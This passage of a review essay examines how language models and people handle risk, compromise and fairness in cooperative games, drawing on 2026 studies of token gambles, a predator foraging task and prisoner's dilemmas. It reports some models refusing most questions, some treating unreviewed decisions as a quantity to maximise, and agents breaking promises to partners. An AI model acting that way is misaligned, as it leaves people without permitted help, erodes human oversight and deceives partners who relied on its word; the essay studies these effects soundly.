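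OpenAI's full-size models moved steadily towards risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble has an expected payoff of 10, but Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfectly neutral, probably because the sure amounts vary in whole-token steps. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10, where the options tie, switches at about 9.5. OpenAI's smaller models changed less regularly, with values between 7.06 and 10.02, but the smaller GPT-5.6 models were all within half a token of neutral.

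A person with the median estimates from prospect theory would value this gamble at about 7.5 tokens, almost the same as GPT-4.1. The match may be a coincidence, since the two figures come from very different studies. Still, a designer would have got roughly typical human caution from GPT-4.1 in this task without asking for it, but would not get it from GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models are more risk-neutral because they calculate the expected value and act on it. Older models were closer to neutral when they saw all the options side by side or wrote out their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier. But in more realistic scenarios, a failure to do the arithmetic did not explain why older models went against the expected value. The researchers had two other language models classify 13,538 replies in which a model did so. Most of the models had stated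 an expected value in at least 93% of these replies and rarely got it wrong. Older models more often let details of the story outweigh the expected value.

Newer models often ignored the story altogether. Among replies that followed the expected value, the share that never discussed the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. (A model's written reasoning may not show how it actually reached its choice, so this is suggestive.)

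Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception among current models, as it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one, it managed a pension fund for teachers and could choose a sure return of 5.5% a year or an even chance of 12% or 2%. It noted that the gamble had the higher expected return, but chose the sure return because a shortfall would hurt retirees who had little chance to recover. In another, the options differed in how many decisions out of 100 would go without human review, and it chose a certain 14 over an even chance of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash treated the number of unreviewed decisions as something to maximise.

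Opus 5 was also the least stable of the four models whose stability the researchers tested most thoroughly. When it answered the same question repeatedly, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with 0.034 or less for the other three. A higher standard deviation means less stability, although one sentence in the paper calls Opus 5 substantially more stable on the basis of these scores. Switching between presenting the sure amounts together and one at a time moved its certainty equivalent by 1.46 tokens, more than half the distance between GPT-4.1 and neutrality.

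Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. They describe the refusals as a more extreme form of risk aversion, but their results cast doubt on this. On the question about unreviewed decisions, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A dislike of risk should not depend on the order of the options, and the researchers suspect that the wording set off the refusals. In a cooperative task, refusing also differs from choosing the safe option. A partner who takes the joint option needs the other player to make a move, and a machine that declines to choose could leave that partner with nothing.

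### When neutral models become cautious

A model that is neutral about risk with 20 tokens may not be neutral with money. In a separate test, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, with one payoff always 50% above that value and the other 50% below. GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral at the lowest stakes but gave up about 8% of the expected value for certainty at the highest, which means accepting around $9.2 million instead of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 went from about 5% to 15%, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 10% to 24%. Two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

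People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, so the larger models may have learned this pattern from human text. A trial with small sums may not predict how a model will behave with large ones. A model that cooperates with someone over a few dollars could choose the safe option when that person later relies on it for a large joint investment.

Several models also changed their choices according to who would receive the tokens.

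| Model | Tokens for the model itself | Tokens for a person | Tokens for another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

The figures are certainty equivalents that Mikaelson and colleagues measured for tokens that brought no further reward. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI respectively. When the models chose for a person, the researchers asked them to estimate what that person would want. Kimi K3 and Opus 5 then came close to the 7.5 tokens that prospect theory gives for the median person, while GPT-5.6 Sol made no allowance for risk. Whether a machine should make such an allowance depends on whose risk attitude should count, which is an ethical question that these measurements cannot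 settle.

The method has limits that matter for cooperation. All the gambles had even odds, so the tests could not show whether models overweight small probabilities or discount near-certain ones, as people do. Most questions offered two options side by side, which gave a model little reason to treat the sure amount as its own and therefore little reason to show loss aversion. A model may also prefer a sure amount because extra tokens are worth less to it, and the researchers did not try to separate this from a dislike of risk. They also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

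None of these gambles depended on a partner either. If GPT-5.6 treated a partner's reliability exactly like the odds of a lottery, it would take the joint option in the stag hunt whenever it put the chance of the partner cooperating above about 70%. The tests don't show what chance it would assign, and a risk-neutral model that rated people as less reliable than that would still play safe every time.

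### Models beside the human range

Mikaelson and colleagues' results suggest that many current models have moved away from human caution. In July 2026, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) had compared six slightly older models with 100 people on the same three tasks. The tasks were flying a simulated drone in wind, judging how urgently a patient needed care, and investing money in a changing market. People ranged from very cautious to very bold, while the models clustered in a narrow band near the human mean.

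Sun and colleagues separated what an agent believes from how it acts. Each participant rated the danger of the situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted the participant's action into one of five levels, from most cautious to most aggressive. They then compared actions at the same level of perceived danger. If two agents both order urgent care, but the first rated the danger at 80 and the second at 40, the second has the more cautious attitude, which counting actions alone would not show.

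The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Sun and colleagues measured where a model falls within the spread of people, on a scale that doesn't mark where maximising expected value would fall. Mikaelson and colleagues measured how far a model departs from expected value and did not test people. If people vary widely on both sides of risk neutrality in a task, a group of models could be both at the human average and near risk neutrality.

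The tasks also gave the models different information. The token gamble states its odds and payoffs, so a model can do the calculation in one line. A drone pilot in gusting wind has no such numbers, so a model may fall back on whatever level of caution is common in its training text. The July study also used different models (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) from the November study (GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5).

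Sun and colleagues also report that a model's risk attitude carries over from one task to another, though the evidence is mixed. The six models ranked in the same order of boldness in the medical and investment tasks, but xAI's Grok 4 was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The order was the same in all three tasks only after the researchers left Grok 4 out. One exception among six models is a large share of the evidence, and a designer who had tested Grok 4 only on the drone task would have wrongly expected it to be bold in the other two.

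It is also unclear how narrow the band of models is. In the University of Florida news article *AI with attitude?* (October 2026), Jing Du, who led the July study, discusses a newer paper from his group. He says they looked for, and found, as much variation among models as among people. This is hard to reconcile with the narrow band, though the newer paper may have used other models or another measure. Du also says that training on human feedback changed the models' risk attitudes considerably, and that companies do this training differently. Models from different companies could therefore come to have different risk attitudes, even if each company were aiming for something moderate.

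A colleague of Du's says in the same article that people often misjudge how much risk a model will take. In a stag hunt, this mistake can do as much harm as a real difference in attitudes toward risk. A person who wrongly thinks a risk-neutral machine is risk-averse will take the safe option and leave the machine with nothing.

### How people with different risk attitudes compromise

In the stag hunt a player must either join or not, so two players with different attitudes cannot compromise. Wenning Deng, Ketika Garg and Dean Mobbs designed a task that allows compromise, and published the results in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2026. In the game, described in Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making*, players look for rewards at nine locations while a predator may attack them. Higher-numbered locations offer larger rewards but are more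 dangerous.

The reward at each location is the square of its number, so location 1 is worth 1 point, location 2 is worth 4 and location 9 is worth 81. An attack deducts 10 points wherever it happens. Players know the rewards but have to learn the chance of an attack from experience. They first play 120 rounds alone, against two predators that differ in how often they attack. Then they play 60 rounds with a stranger. In each of these 60 rounds, both players predict the other's choice and make their own in private. The pair then goes to the midpoint of the two choices, rounded up, and both players receive the same result.

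In this design, the rounds played alone measure how much risk each player likes, and the predictions separately measure what each player expects of their partner. Giving both players equal results also removes most questions of fairness, although they can still disagree about how far to go.

The researchers ran the study on 250 people and then repeated it on another 514. *Blame and Compromise During Risky Dyadic Foraging*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that people tended to move towards their partner's preference. How far they moved depended on how far apart the two preferences were and on whether the partner also compromised. Compromising earned cautious players more, which is unsurprising because a bolder partner drew them towards locations with higher average rewards.

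Compromise could mean that people became bolder or more timid in company, or that they kept their own attitude and made room for their partner's. To find out which, the researchers fitted models to each person's choices. All the models start from the value of a location to the player alone:

Q(x) = V(x) × r(x)^θ − (1 − V(x)) × 10^θ

V(x) is the player's estimate of the chance that location x is safe, and r(x) is its reward. The exponent θ is the player's risk attitude. It is 1 for a risk-neutral player and below 1 for a risk-averse one.

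Invented figures can show how θ works. Say that two players both think location 3 is safe 85% of the time and location 6 is safe 60% of the time. With θ = 1, location 3 is worth 6.2 and location 6 is worth 17.6, so the risk-neutral player goes to 6. With θ = 0.33, the values are 1.43 and 1.10, and the other player goes to 3. They agree about the danger and still choose differently. (The formula applies the same exponent to gains and losses and has no separate term for loss aversion, so some of what θ captures in people may really be loss aversion.)

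In the version that worked best, a player also gives weight to the partner's expected choice:

L(x) = w × O(x) + (1 − w) × Q(x)

Here Q(x) is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and O(x) is highest where the player expects the partner to go. A player with w = 0 ignores the partner, and one with w = 1 follows them. If w is negative, a related formula describes a player who goes against the partner.

Deng (2027), in *The Computational Basis of Social Decision-Making*, reports that a model of this kind fitted 68% of people better than two rivals did. In one rival, the player ignores the partner. In the other, which was best for only 21%, having a partner shifts the player's own risk attitude by a fixed amount. So most people seem to have adjusted their choices for their partner without becoming much bolder or more cautious themselves. A machine that watched only the joint rounds could easily mistake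 this adjustment for the person's real preference.

### One partner at location 3

In this task, the pair goes to the midpoint of the two partners' choices. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that its cautious partner will choose location 3. People playing alone chose location 4.9 on average, so a machine that copies the average person picks 5, and the pair goes to 4. A machine that matches its partner picks 3, and the pair goes to 3. A machine aiming for location 6 can pick 9, which takes the pair to 6 and completely offsets the partner's caution.

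The machine at location 9 is adapting only for its own benefit, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone or concede anything. The partner asked for a location worth 9 points and ends up at one that is worth 36 but has a greater danger of attack.

The partner can respond by dropping to location 1, which brings the midpoint down to 5. The machine is already at 9, the top of the scale, so it cannot move further to offset this. If the partner were paired with the copy at location 5 instead, dropping to 1 would bring the midpoint down to 3. A determined person can steer the copy much more easily, and whether that is a weakness or a safeguard depends on whose preference should prevail.

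Pairs of people can also work against each other, and researchers at Caltech link this conflict to blame. After each round, the players divided the credit for a reward or the blame for an attack. People tended to claim more credit than blame. The player who had chosen the safer location took an average of 47% of the credit for rewards but only 30% of the blame for attacks. People with a larger gap between the credit and blame they claimed also gave less weight to their partner's preference. This correlation does not show that blame caused the conflict, since people who care little about their partner may do both.

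### Pairs of language models

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave the task to 800 agents and compared them with the 764 people. All the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, an older language model from Meta. Without special instructions, the agents were slightly more cautious than people and much more like one another, so the researchers prompted them to be cautious, neutral or bold and then paired them up.

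The prompt for the cautious agents described risk neutrality. It contained instructions to favour the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly. With this model, it still produced very cautious behaviour, with a θ of 0.33 compared with 0.74 for people. Explicit instructions to be cautious had produced even more caution, keeping every agent at location 1 in every round. A designer would therefore have to test how a prompt affects behaviour instead of relying on its wording.

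Caution lowered scores in this task. Playing alone, the cautious agents chose location 3.1 on average and earned 7.7 points a round. The bold agents chose 7.2 and earned 14.7, although the predator caught them in 58% of rounds, compared with 15% for the cautious agents. A pair that maximised its points would usually have to go further out than its cautious member liked.

Both people and agents moved towards their partners, but the bolder player moved more in human pairs and the more cautious one moved more in agent pairs. On average, the bolder person moved 0.54 locations and the more cautious person 0.34, while the cautious agent moved 0.67 and the bold agent 0.36. Some of this movement may not be due to the partner, because a player who happened to choose unusually high or low numbers when alone will tend to drift back towards the middle anyway.

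The average weight on the partner, w, was 0.34 for people and 0.21 for agents. The weight was zero or negative for 22% of people and 42% of agents. The agents' average was 0.39 in cautious-neutral pairs, but 0.12 in cautious-bold pairs and zero in neutral-bold pairs, the two kinds of pair with the most to disagree about.

People and agents differed most clearly in how they adjusted from one round to the next. A person moved about 0.37 of a location towards their partner in the next round for each location of distance between them, while an agent moved only 0.08. People also responded to what their partner had just done. If a cautious partner stepped forward by one location, the bolder person typically stepped back by about 0.15. If the partner retreated, the bolder person stepped forward by a similar amount. This response can reward a concession or punish a withdrawal. The agents' response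 was 0.02, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The comparison between people and agents is not entirely even. People's choices may vary more from round to round, and a player who has made an unusual choice will often move back towards their partner's by chance. That would exaggerate the human response to distance. The agents also received the same prompts about risk in every round, which may have kept their choices from changing. Okada and colleagues say that the prompts may have made the agents more predictable than people, so that they had less to learn about each other.

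Okada and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones may respond more readily to a partner. Neither study paired a person with a machine. But people compromised more when their partner did too, which suggests what could go wrong in such a pair. If a person compromised with one of these agents, the agent would hardly compromise in return, and the person might soon go back to their own preferred location or start pulling the other way.

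## Fairness: unequal shares, turn-taking and reciprocity

Both players in the predator task received the same reward, so neither could resent the other's share. Most joint work divides gains less evenly. Suppose a person and a machine can each settle for 7 points a round, or one of them can take 14 and leave the other 4. If both try for the 14, both get nothing. The unequal split gives the pair 18 points in total, compared with 14 for the safe option, so the efficient plan leaves one of them with the smaller share every round.

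People could judge the machine's conduct in this game by several standards. *Equal outcomes* means both sides end up with the same number of points. *Equal turns* means both sides get the big share equally often, which produces equal outcomes only if every turn is worth the same. If the big share rose to 20 in every second round, the player who got it in those rounds would be well ahead after an equal number of turns. *Reciprocity* means answering a favour with a favour, or a grab with a grab. A *kept promise* means doing what one announced, whoever gains from it.

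These standards can conflict. Suppose the two have agreed to alternate, and the machine has promised the person the 14 in round 4. The person then takes the 14 in round 3, which was the machine's turn. If the machine takes the 14 in round 4, it evens up the points and the turns and responds in kind, but breaks its promise. Whether the person thinks it acted fairly depends on which standard they apply.

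### The cost of an unequal share

Economists often start with outcomes, which are the easiest of these to measure. The best-known formula comes from Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's *A theory of fairness, competition, and cooperation* (1999). For two players it is:

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

U is the value of a result to a player who receives x while the partner receives y. To get U, α is subtracted from x for each point the player is behind, and β for each point they are ahead. A player can't be both behind and ahead, so at most one of these subtractions applies.

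Suppose a person puts a weight of 0.8 on being behind and 0.3 on being ahead. If the machine takes the 14 every round, the person gets 4 points and is 10 behind, so each round is worth 4 − 0.8 × 10 = −4 to them. A round in which both get nothing is worth 0. The person therefore prefers both getting nothing, even though they give up 4 points each round. An algorithm that models people as maximising their own points would mistake this preference for an error and might hold out until the person corrected it, as the robot did when it tried to keep the squares in the Block Dilemma.

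Anyone with an α above 0.4 would make the same choice. The *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing, offers evidence on how common this is. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) review earlier experiments in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* and report that people often reject offers below 20% of the total. In the formula, a person who rejects everything below 20% and accepts everything above it has an α of one third. That person would narrowly accept the 4 points, which are 22% of 18. The person in the example, with an α of 0.8, would reject anything below about 31%.

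Other evidence suggests a much weaker dislike of being behind. The average participant in the sharing experiment by von Schenk and colleagues gave it a weight of only about 0.07 in Fehr and Schmidt's terms (the α that von Schenk and colleagues report has the opposite sign). Someone with that weight would value the permanent small share at 3.3 points and would never fight over it.

Participants varied widely around these averages, which may explain part of the difference. Among those paired with a person, 11% belonged to a type that strongly wanted to be ahead and to avoid falling behind. The games also differ. In the ultimatum game, the other player chooses to make a low offer, and the responder may be punishing that choice more than the unequal split. A machine that modelled only how much its partner disliked unequal totals could miss this.

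### The period over which people compare

Alternating who gets the larger share evens out an unequal split over two rounds, with each side getting 18 points. How much the person in the example values this depends on whether they compare payoffs in each round or over both. In the round where they get 14, they are 10 ahead, which is worth 14 − 0.3 × 10 = 11 to them. In the other round, they are 10 behind, which is worth −4. If they judge each round separately, alternating is worth an average of 3.5 a round. If they judge the two rounds together, they see no inequality and value it at 9 a round.

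| Arrangement | Value per round, judged round by round | Value per round, judged over both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Machine always takes the 14 | −4 | −4 |
| Both take nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Both take 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Machine and person alternate | 3.5 | 9 |

With the same weights and payoffs, the same person would choose the safe split in one case and alternation in the other. If they judge round by round, they prefer alternation only when α and β add up to less than 0.4. A machine therefore needs to know the period over which its partner judges fairness, which it can't infer from how much they dislike inequality.

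Some people may keep a running total and mind any gap it shows after each round, so the order of turns matters to them. If the machine takes the first 14, the person is 10 behind after round 1 and level after round 2, so the rounds are worth −4 and 14 to them, an average of 5. If the person takes the first 14, they are 10 ahead and then level, so the rounds are worth 11 and 4, an average of 7.5. The safe split is worth 7, so a machine that lets the person go first can make turn-taking acceptable to somebody who would otherwise refuse it. The machine risks losing 3 points, the difference between the safe share and the small one, if the person then goes back to the safe plan.

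A machine may also be able to lengthen the period. A person who gets 4 points and hears nothing has little reason to think about the next round. If the machine says beforehand that they will get the 14 points next time, they can treat the two rounds as one bargain. The robot's strategy signals in the Block Dilemma may have worked partly this way, though nobody measured whether participants judged the rounds together or separately.

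### Dividing things among other people

Some evidence on the period comes from choices in which the person or machine dividing the gains takes no share. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked people which drink a hotel manager should serve to two guests. Participants saw how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks, and picked one drink for both. One set of options looked like this:

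| Drink | Less happy guest | Happier guest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Second | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Third | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Fourth | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Each drink is the best by a different rule. The first is the most equal, the second does the most for whichever guest is worse off (a rule known as *maximin*), the third has the largest total, and the fourth makes one guest as happy as possible. Participants made 20 such choices, and the researchers worked out which rule best fitted each person's choices.

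Maximin fitted 83% of the participants who played the manager themselves and 63% of those who chose for a robot manager. Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between what people wanted from human and robot managers. But each group had only about 35 people, and the largest-total rule fitted 17% of the robot group and 3% of the human group. People may want a robot manager to be somewhat more efficient than a human one, and a study this small could easily miss that difference. The equality rule fitted only 6% of each group, so few participants wanted to make the happier guest worse off just to close the gap.

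Views shifted when participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. Maximin then fitted only 48%, and more people favoured a large total or one very happy guest. One of them explained that "one of us might as well be very happy". People may therefore give a designer more cautious advice about how a machine should treat others than they would give about their own drinks. No one received a drink or money based on their choice, so real stakes could change the answer again.

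In a second experiment, 45 new participants served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Most seem to have kept a running total of each guest's enjoyment rather than giving each guest their favourite in turn. Maximin fitted 87% of those who served two drinks when the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment over both drinks, compared with 58% for the first drink alone and 46% for the second. In a third experiment, other people saw the totals directly, and maximin fitted over 80% of these participants.

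In the game with 14 and 4, the maximin choice depends on how many rounds are counted. Over one round it is the safe split, because the worse-off side gets 7 points instead of 4. Over two rounds it is alternating, which gives each side 18 points instead of 14. The participants who kept running totals would presumably approve of a machine that let two people take turns, as long as the second person got their turn. But those participants were bystanders, and someone who has just received the 4 may be less willing to judge by the total over both rounds.

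### Whether a machine can have a share

The example treats the machine's 14 points as a share like the person's. If an owner receives the machine's points, that owner has a claim to a fair share. But if the machine's points are only a score, people do best when the person takes the 14 every round, and turn-taking would waste those points in half the rounds.

A machine can also need something to do its job. A delivery robot that always gave up its place at the charging point would soon be useless. Its turn at the charger is a requirement of the service, and people can weigh it like any other requirement without deciding whether the robot deserves it.

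People mostly seem to think that machines don't need or desire money. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated their agreement that machines do, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 26, compared with 83 for the same statement about humans. Agreement that machines can *behave* as if they desire money, because someone programmed them to, averaged 65.

Their own experiment, with 1,198 participants in the United States, measured people's reluctance to earn more than their partner. A participant who was ahead would give up about £0.53 to raise another person's payoff by £1, about £0.31 to do the same for a machine whose earnings went to a human, and roughly nothing for the other machines. Participants also mildly disliked earning less than their partner, whichever kind of partner they had. A machine with no human beneficiary can therefore annoy people a little by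 taking the larger share, but it gets no credit for leaving that share to them.

Reciprocity also depended on who received a machine's earnings. In one version of the experiment, a first player could either set the division or let the participant choose between two other divisions. Letting the participant choose was sometimes kind, because it meant giving up a better result. Participants reciprocated a person's kindness by giving more weight to that person's payoff. They did much the same for a machine if a human received its earnings. They did not reciprocate if no human benefited or if they were told nothing about who did. The machines imitated human first players, so different behavior can't explain this result.

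This is a problem for a machine that starts turn-taking by letting the person go first. Its strategy may depend on the person feeling that they owe it a turn, but many people will feel no such debt to a machine whose points benefit nobody. The problem is smaller in a repeated game, where returning the favour is also in the person's own interest. Participants in this experiment did not have that incentive, because they made separate decisions with no future rounds.

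It should help to tell people where the machine's earnings go, since those who don't know seem to choose a convenient answer. Among participants who received no information about the earnings, 42% said afterwards that the money went to no one. Among 150 other people who saw the same instructions but had no decision to make, only 18% thought so. The participants who made decisions had a reason to believe it, because it made keeping the money easier to justify.

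### Agents that keep or break promises

When people and machines can talk, people also judge what the machine does against what it said. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) studied this with 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, who played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for money, with a new partner each round. Before choosing, each partner sent the other two messages. They could promise to cooperate, but these promises were not binding.

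Some students played with other students and some with agents that ran on GPT-4. Wang and colleagues gave each agent one of three personas. The selfish agent played only for its own payoff, and the cooperative agent played for the best joint result. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common one but gave its own slightly more weight. The prompts contained no instructions about when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise. Half the students knew whether they were playing with humans or machines. The others knew only that their partner could be either. The main results were the same for both groups.

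Only the fair agent got about as much cooperation from people as human partners did. The estimated difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation and not significant (p = 0.3). With 144 students in each group, the data are also compatible with a gap of about a third of a standard deviation, so a modest machine penalty could remain. People cooperated clearly less with the cooperative agent, by about half a standard deviation, and even less with the selfish one.

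In their messages, students agreed to cooperate with the fair agent more often than with one another. They broke more of their promises to it than to other students, but fewer than to the other two agents. So some of the machine penalty remained, and the fair agent seems to have made up for it by securing more agreements.

The cooperative agent almost never broke its promises, the fair agent occasionally did, and the selfish agent often did. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve to the data from all three, relating people's cooperation to how often the agent broke its promises. Cooperation rises at first as broken promises become more frequent, then falls steeply and levels off. Judging by the published coefficients, cooperation peaks when the agent breaks about 18% of its promises. If the curve is logistic, which is usual for rates, cooperation at the peak is at most about 6 percentage points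 higher than with an agent that never breaks a promise, and it could fall by as much as 27 points from the peak to the lowest point.

Wang and colleagues say that their findings are correlations, so the experiment does not show that a machine should break a promise now and then. The agents at the left end of the curve are largely the cooperative ones and those at the right end largely the selfish ones, so the curve mostly repeats the comparison between the personas. The personas also differed in what they wrote, how often they reached agreements and how often they cooperated, any of which could have influenced people. The agents also reviewed past results before choosing, so they may have broken some promises in response to students who had defected.

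The students' ratings offer little support for the idea that broken promises helped. Students rated both the cooperative and the fair agent as more trustworthy and likeable than human partners, so distrust does not explain why the cooperative agent failed. Students cooperated more with agents they thought intelligent, but agents that broke more promises seemed only slightly more intelligent (a correlation of 0.11).

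The best predictor of cooperation was how much students expected other students to cooperate with the same kind of agent. These estimates were highest for the fair agent. For the cooperative agent they were split, as if some students thought everyone would cooperate in return and others thought everyone would take advantage of it. However, students gave their estimates after the game, and those who had cooperated may have assumed that others did the same.

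Fehr and Schmidt's formula may explain why an agent that always cooperates might do badly. In the version of the game that Anwar and Georgalos used, a player who defects against a sure cooperator gains 7 points and ends up 37 ahead. Defecting is worthwhile only if the player's β is below 0.19. Von Schenk and colleagues estimated β at 0.35 towards people, about 0.25 towards machines with a human beneficiary and close to zero towards machines without one. On these figures, an average person would cooperate with a reliably cooperative human but exploit a reliably cooperative machine whose points went to nobody. Wang and colleagues describe payments to the students but none on behalf of the agents. The explanation is incomplete, because people with a β near zero should have exploited the fair agent as well.

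Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agent's success to reciprocity. They argue that people cooperate willingly but not unconditionally, and that the fair agent came closest to doing the same. Human annotators who read the agents' reasoning found that fair agents mostly broke agreements to avoid risk or inequality, while selfish agents did so for gain. If this is right, the fair agent's readiness to withdraw its cooperation helped it succeed, and the broken promises were a by-product.

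The distinction matters because a machine that breaks promises can be criticized as dishonest, since its partner chose partly based on what it said. The students often broke promises too, but a designer who builds an agent to do so has planned the deception and may repeat it with everyone who uses the product. An agent can be ready to withdraw without deceiving anyone. It could promise to cooperate only if its partner seems likely to, or decline to promise when it has doubts. With a regular partner, it could announce that it will respond to a defection in the next round, and then do so.

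Nobody has tested whether such an agent would draw as much cooperation as the fair one did. A simple experiment could keep the messages and the persona the same and randomly vary whether the agent keeps its word. The mostly cooperative language model in the Anwar and Georgalos experiment did no worse than a human partner, which is somewhat encouraging. However, its partners met it again in the next round, so exploiting it had consequences.

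### How generous language models are

Wang and colleagues had to prompt their agents to be selfish, cooperative or fair. Without such instructions, language models often lean towards generosity. Researchers at the Higher School of Economics in Perm tested ten models from the United States, China and Russia in the *dictator game*, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say (*Journal of the New Economic Association*, 2026). According to Rambler's *Нейросети оказались «альтруистичнее» людей в финансовых вопросах*, a Russian news report on the study, people typically give away 28–30% of the money and the models gave 41–68% more than people did, which works out at about 40–50% of the sum. When the rules also allowed the player to take money from the other side, models did so 29% less often than people and took less.

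People also say a model should choose an equal split. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants rated how appropriate different gifts were in a dictator game. They rated an equal split highest, whether a human or a language model acting for someone made the decision. The models in Perm were therefore closer to what people approve of than to how they actually behave.

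Models vary more in the ultimatum game. Polachek and colleagues gave ten models the instructions from an experiment in Indian villages, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently offered a larger share than the villagers had. Two offered less, and the other four offered more at some sums and less at others. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) likewise found in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* that some models nearly maximised their payoff, some behaved like people, and others gave away more than half. On average, their models gave up more when the responder was human.

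Model versions and prompts may account for some of the disagreement. The Perm researchers counted DeepSeek among the models closest to people, but in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game. Most models also offered less after reading that they already had 493 rupees, which had made little difference to the villagers. Models usually offered more when asked to decide as a human would, including models that were already more generous than people. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) similarly found that giving a model a human identity did not make it behave like a human in dictator games.

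Half of the models that Polachek and colleagues tested gave more in the dictator game than they offered in the ultimatum game. People do the opposite, because the responder in the ultimatum game can refuse an offer and leave the proposer with nothing. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that the models did not understand this threat. The models might also have favoured a player with no power, but that would not explain why they offered less to a player who could refuse.

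An average also reveals little about any single choice. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, each point given away closes the gap by two, so a player with a β below 0.5 gives nothing and one with a β above 0.5 gives half. A human average of about 30% could therefore come from a mixture of people who share equally and people who keep everything. Models vary less than people. *General Social Agents* (2025) describes a model that, without special prompting, chose the same option in nearly every one of six dictator games, although people were divided in most of the games. Even a model with the right average generosity would be a poor stand-in for a particular person.

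The Perm researchers caution that models have no preferences or motives, and say only that their behaviour looks altruistic. Behaviour is what matters to a partner in a cooperative task, and a generous model is unlikely to fight over the 14 points. But it may expect too much generosity in return. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol asked models to predict how people would divide money, and found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently overestimated people's altruism. A machine that relied on such predictions would too readily give up its turn to a partner who never intended to reciprocate.

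## Machines that copy human behaviour

Language models do not reliably behave like people when they are told to decide as a human would. A designer who wants a machine to treat people as other people do has to specify what it should copy. It could copy a typical person's behaviour, the preferences behind that behaviour, or its current partner's most recent action.

### Three things to copy

To copy actions, a designer records people playing and trains a program to choose as they did in each situation. This is *behaviour cloning*. In its usual form, the program gives each action a some probability π(a | h) after the history of play h, and training adjusts its parameters θ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

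maximise over θ: Σᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

Payoffs do not appear in the formula. The program learns that people often cooperate after being helped, without learning why.

Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, made a clone with no parameters to play the prisoner's dilemma in series of rounds. Before each series, it picked one earlier human player at random to imitate until the series ended. If that person had faced exactly the same sequence of moves, the clone drew its next move from what they did then. Otherwise it used a partial match or, as a last resort, other people's choices. A clone like this can be as stubborn or forgiving as one particular person, whereas a clone of the average player would average out these differences.

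A clone has fallbacks because it can copy people only in situations that people have reached. If its partners defect against it more than they would against a person, it will keep encountering histories of play that are rare in its records, where its imitation is least accurate.

Copying preferences avoids some of this. The designer assumes a utility function, such as Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, finds the weights that best explain the recorded choices, and has the machine choose whatever scores highest. In Blonski and colleagues' game, two cooperators get 90 points each, while a lone defector gets 120 and leaves the other with nothing. Suppose the machine's weight on being ahead is 0.35, von Schenk and colleagues' estimate for people facing people. Against a partner who is sure to cooperate, defecting scores 120 − 0.35 × 120 = 78, less than the 90 for cooperating, so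 the machine cooperates. If the payoff for defecting doubled to 240, defecting would score 156 and the machine would defect. A clone trained only on the original game would go on cooperating, because its records don't show that the payoff affects people's choices. The fitted machine can handle new payoffs, but if the formula is wrong about people, the machine will be wrong in every new game too.

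A designer using a language model can skip the fitting and describe a person in the prompt, for example as cautious or fair-minded. Such a *persona prompt* states the preference in words and relies on the model to infer how that person would act.

A machine can copy its partner's latest behaviour without any data about people. The best-known rule for this is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move. If the partner cooperates twice, defects once and then cooperates again, tit-for-tat cooperates three times, defects once and then cooperates again. The rule copies one partner rather than people in general, although many people also respond to others in kind.

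### Whether a copy gets human levels of cooperation

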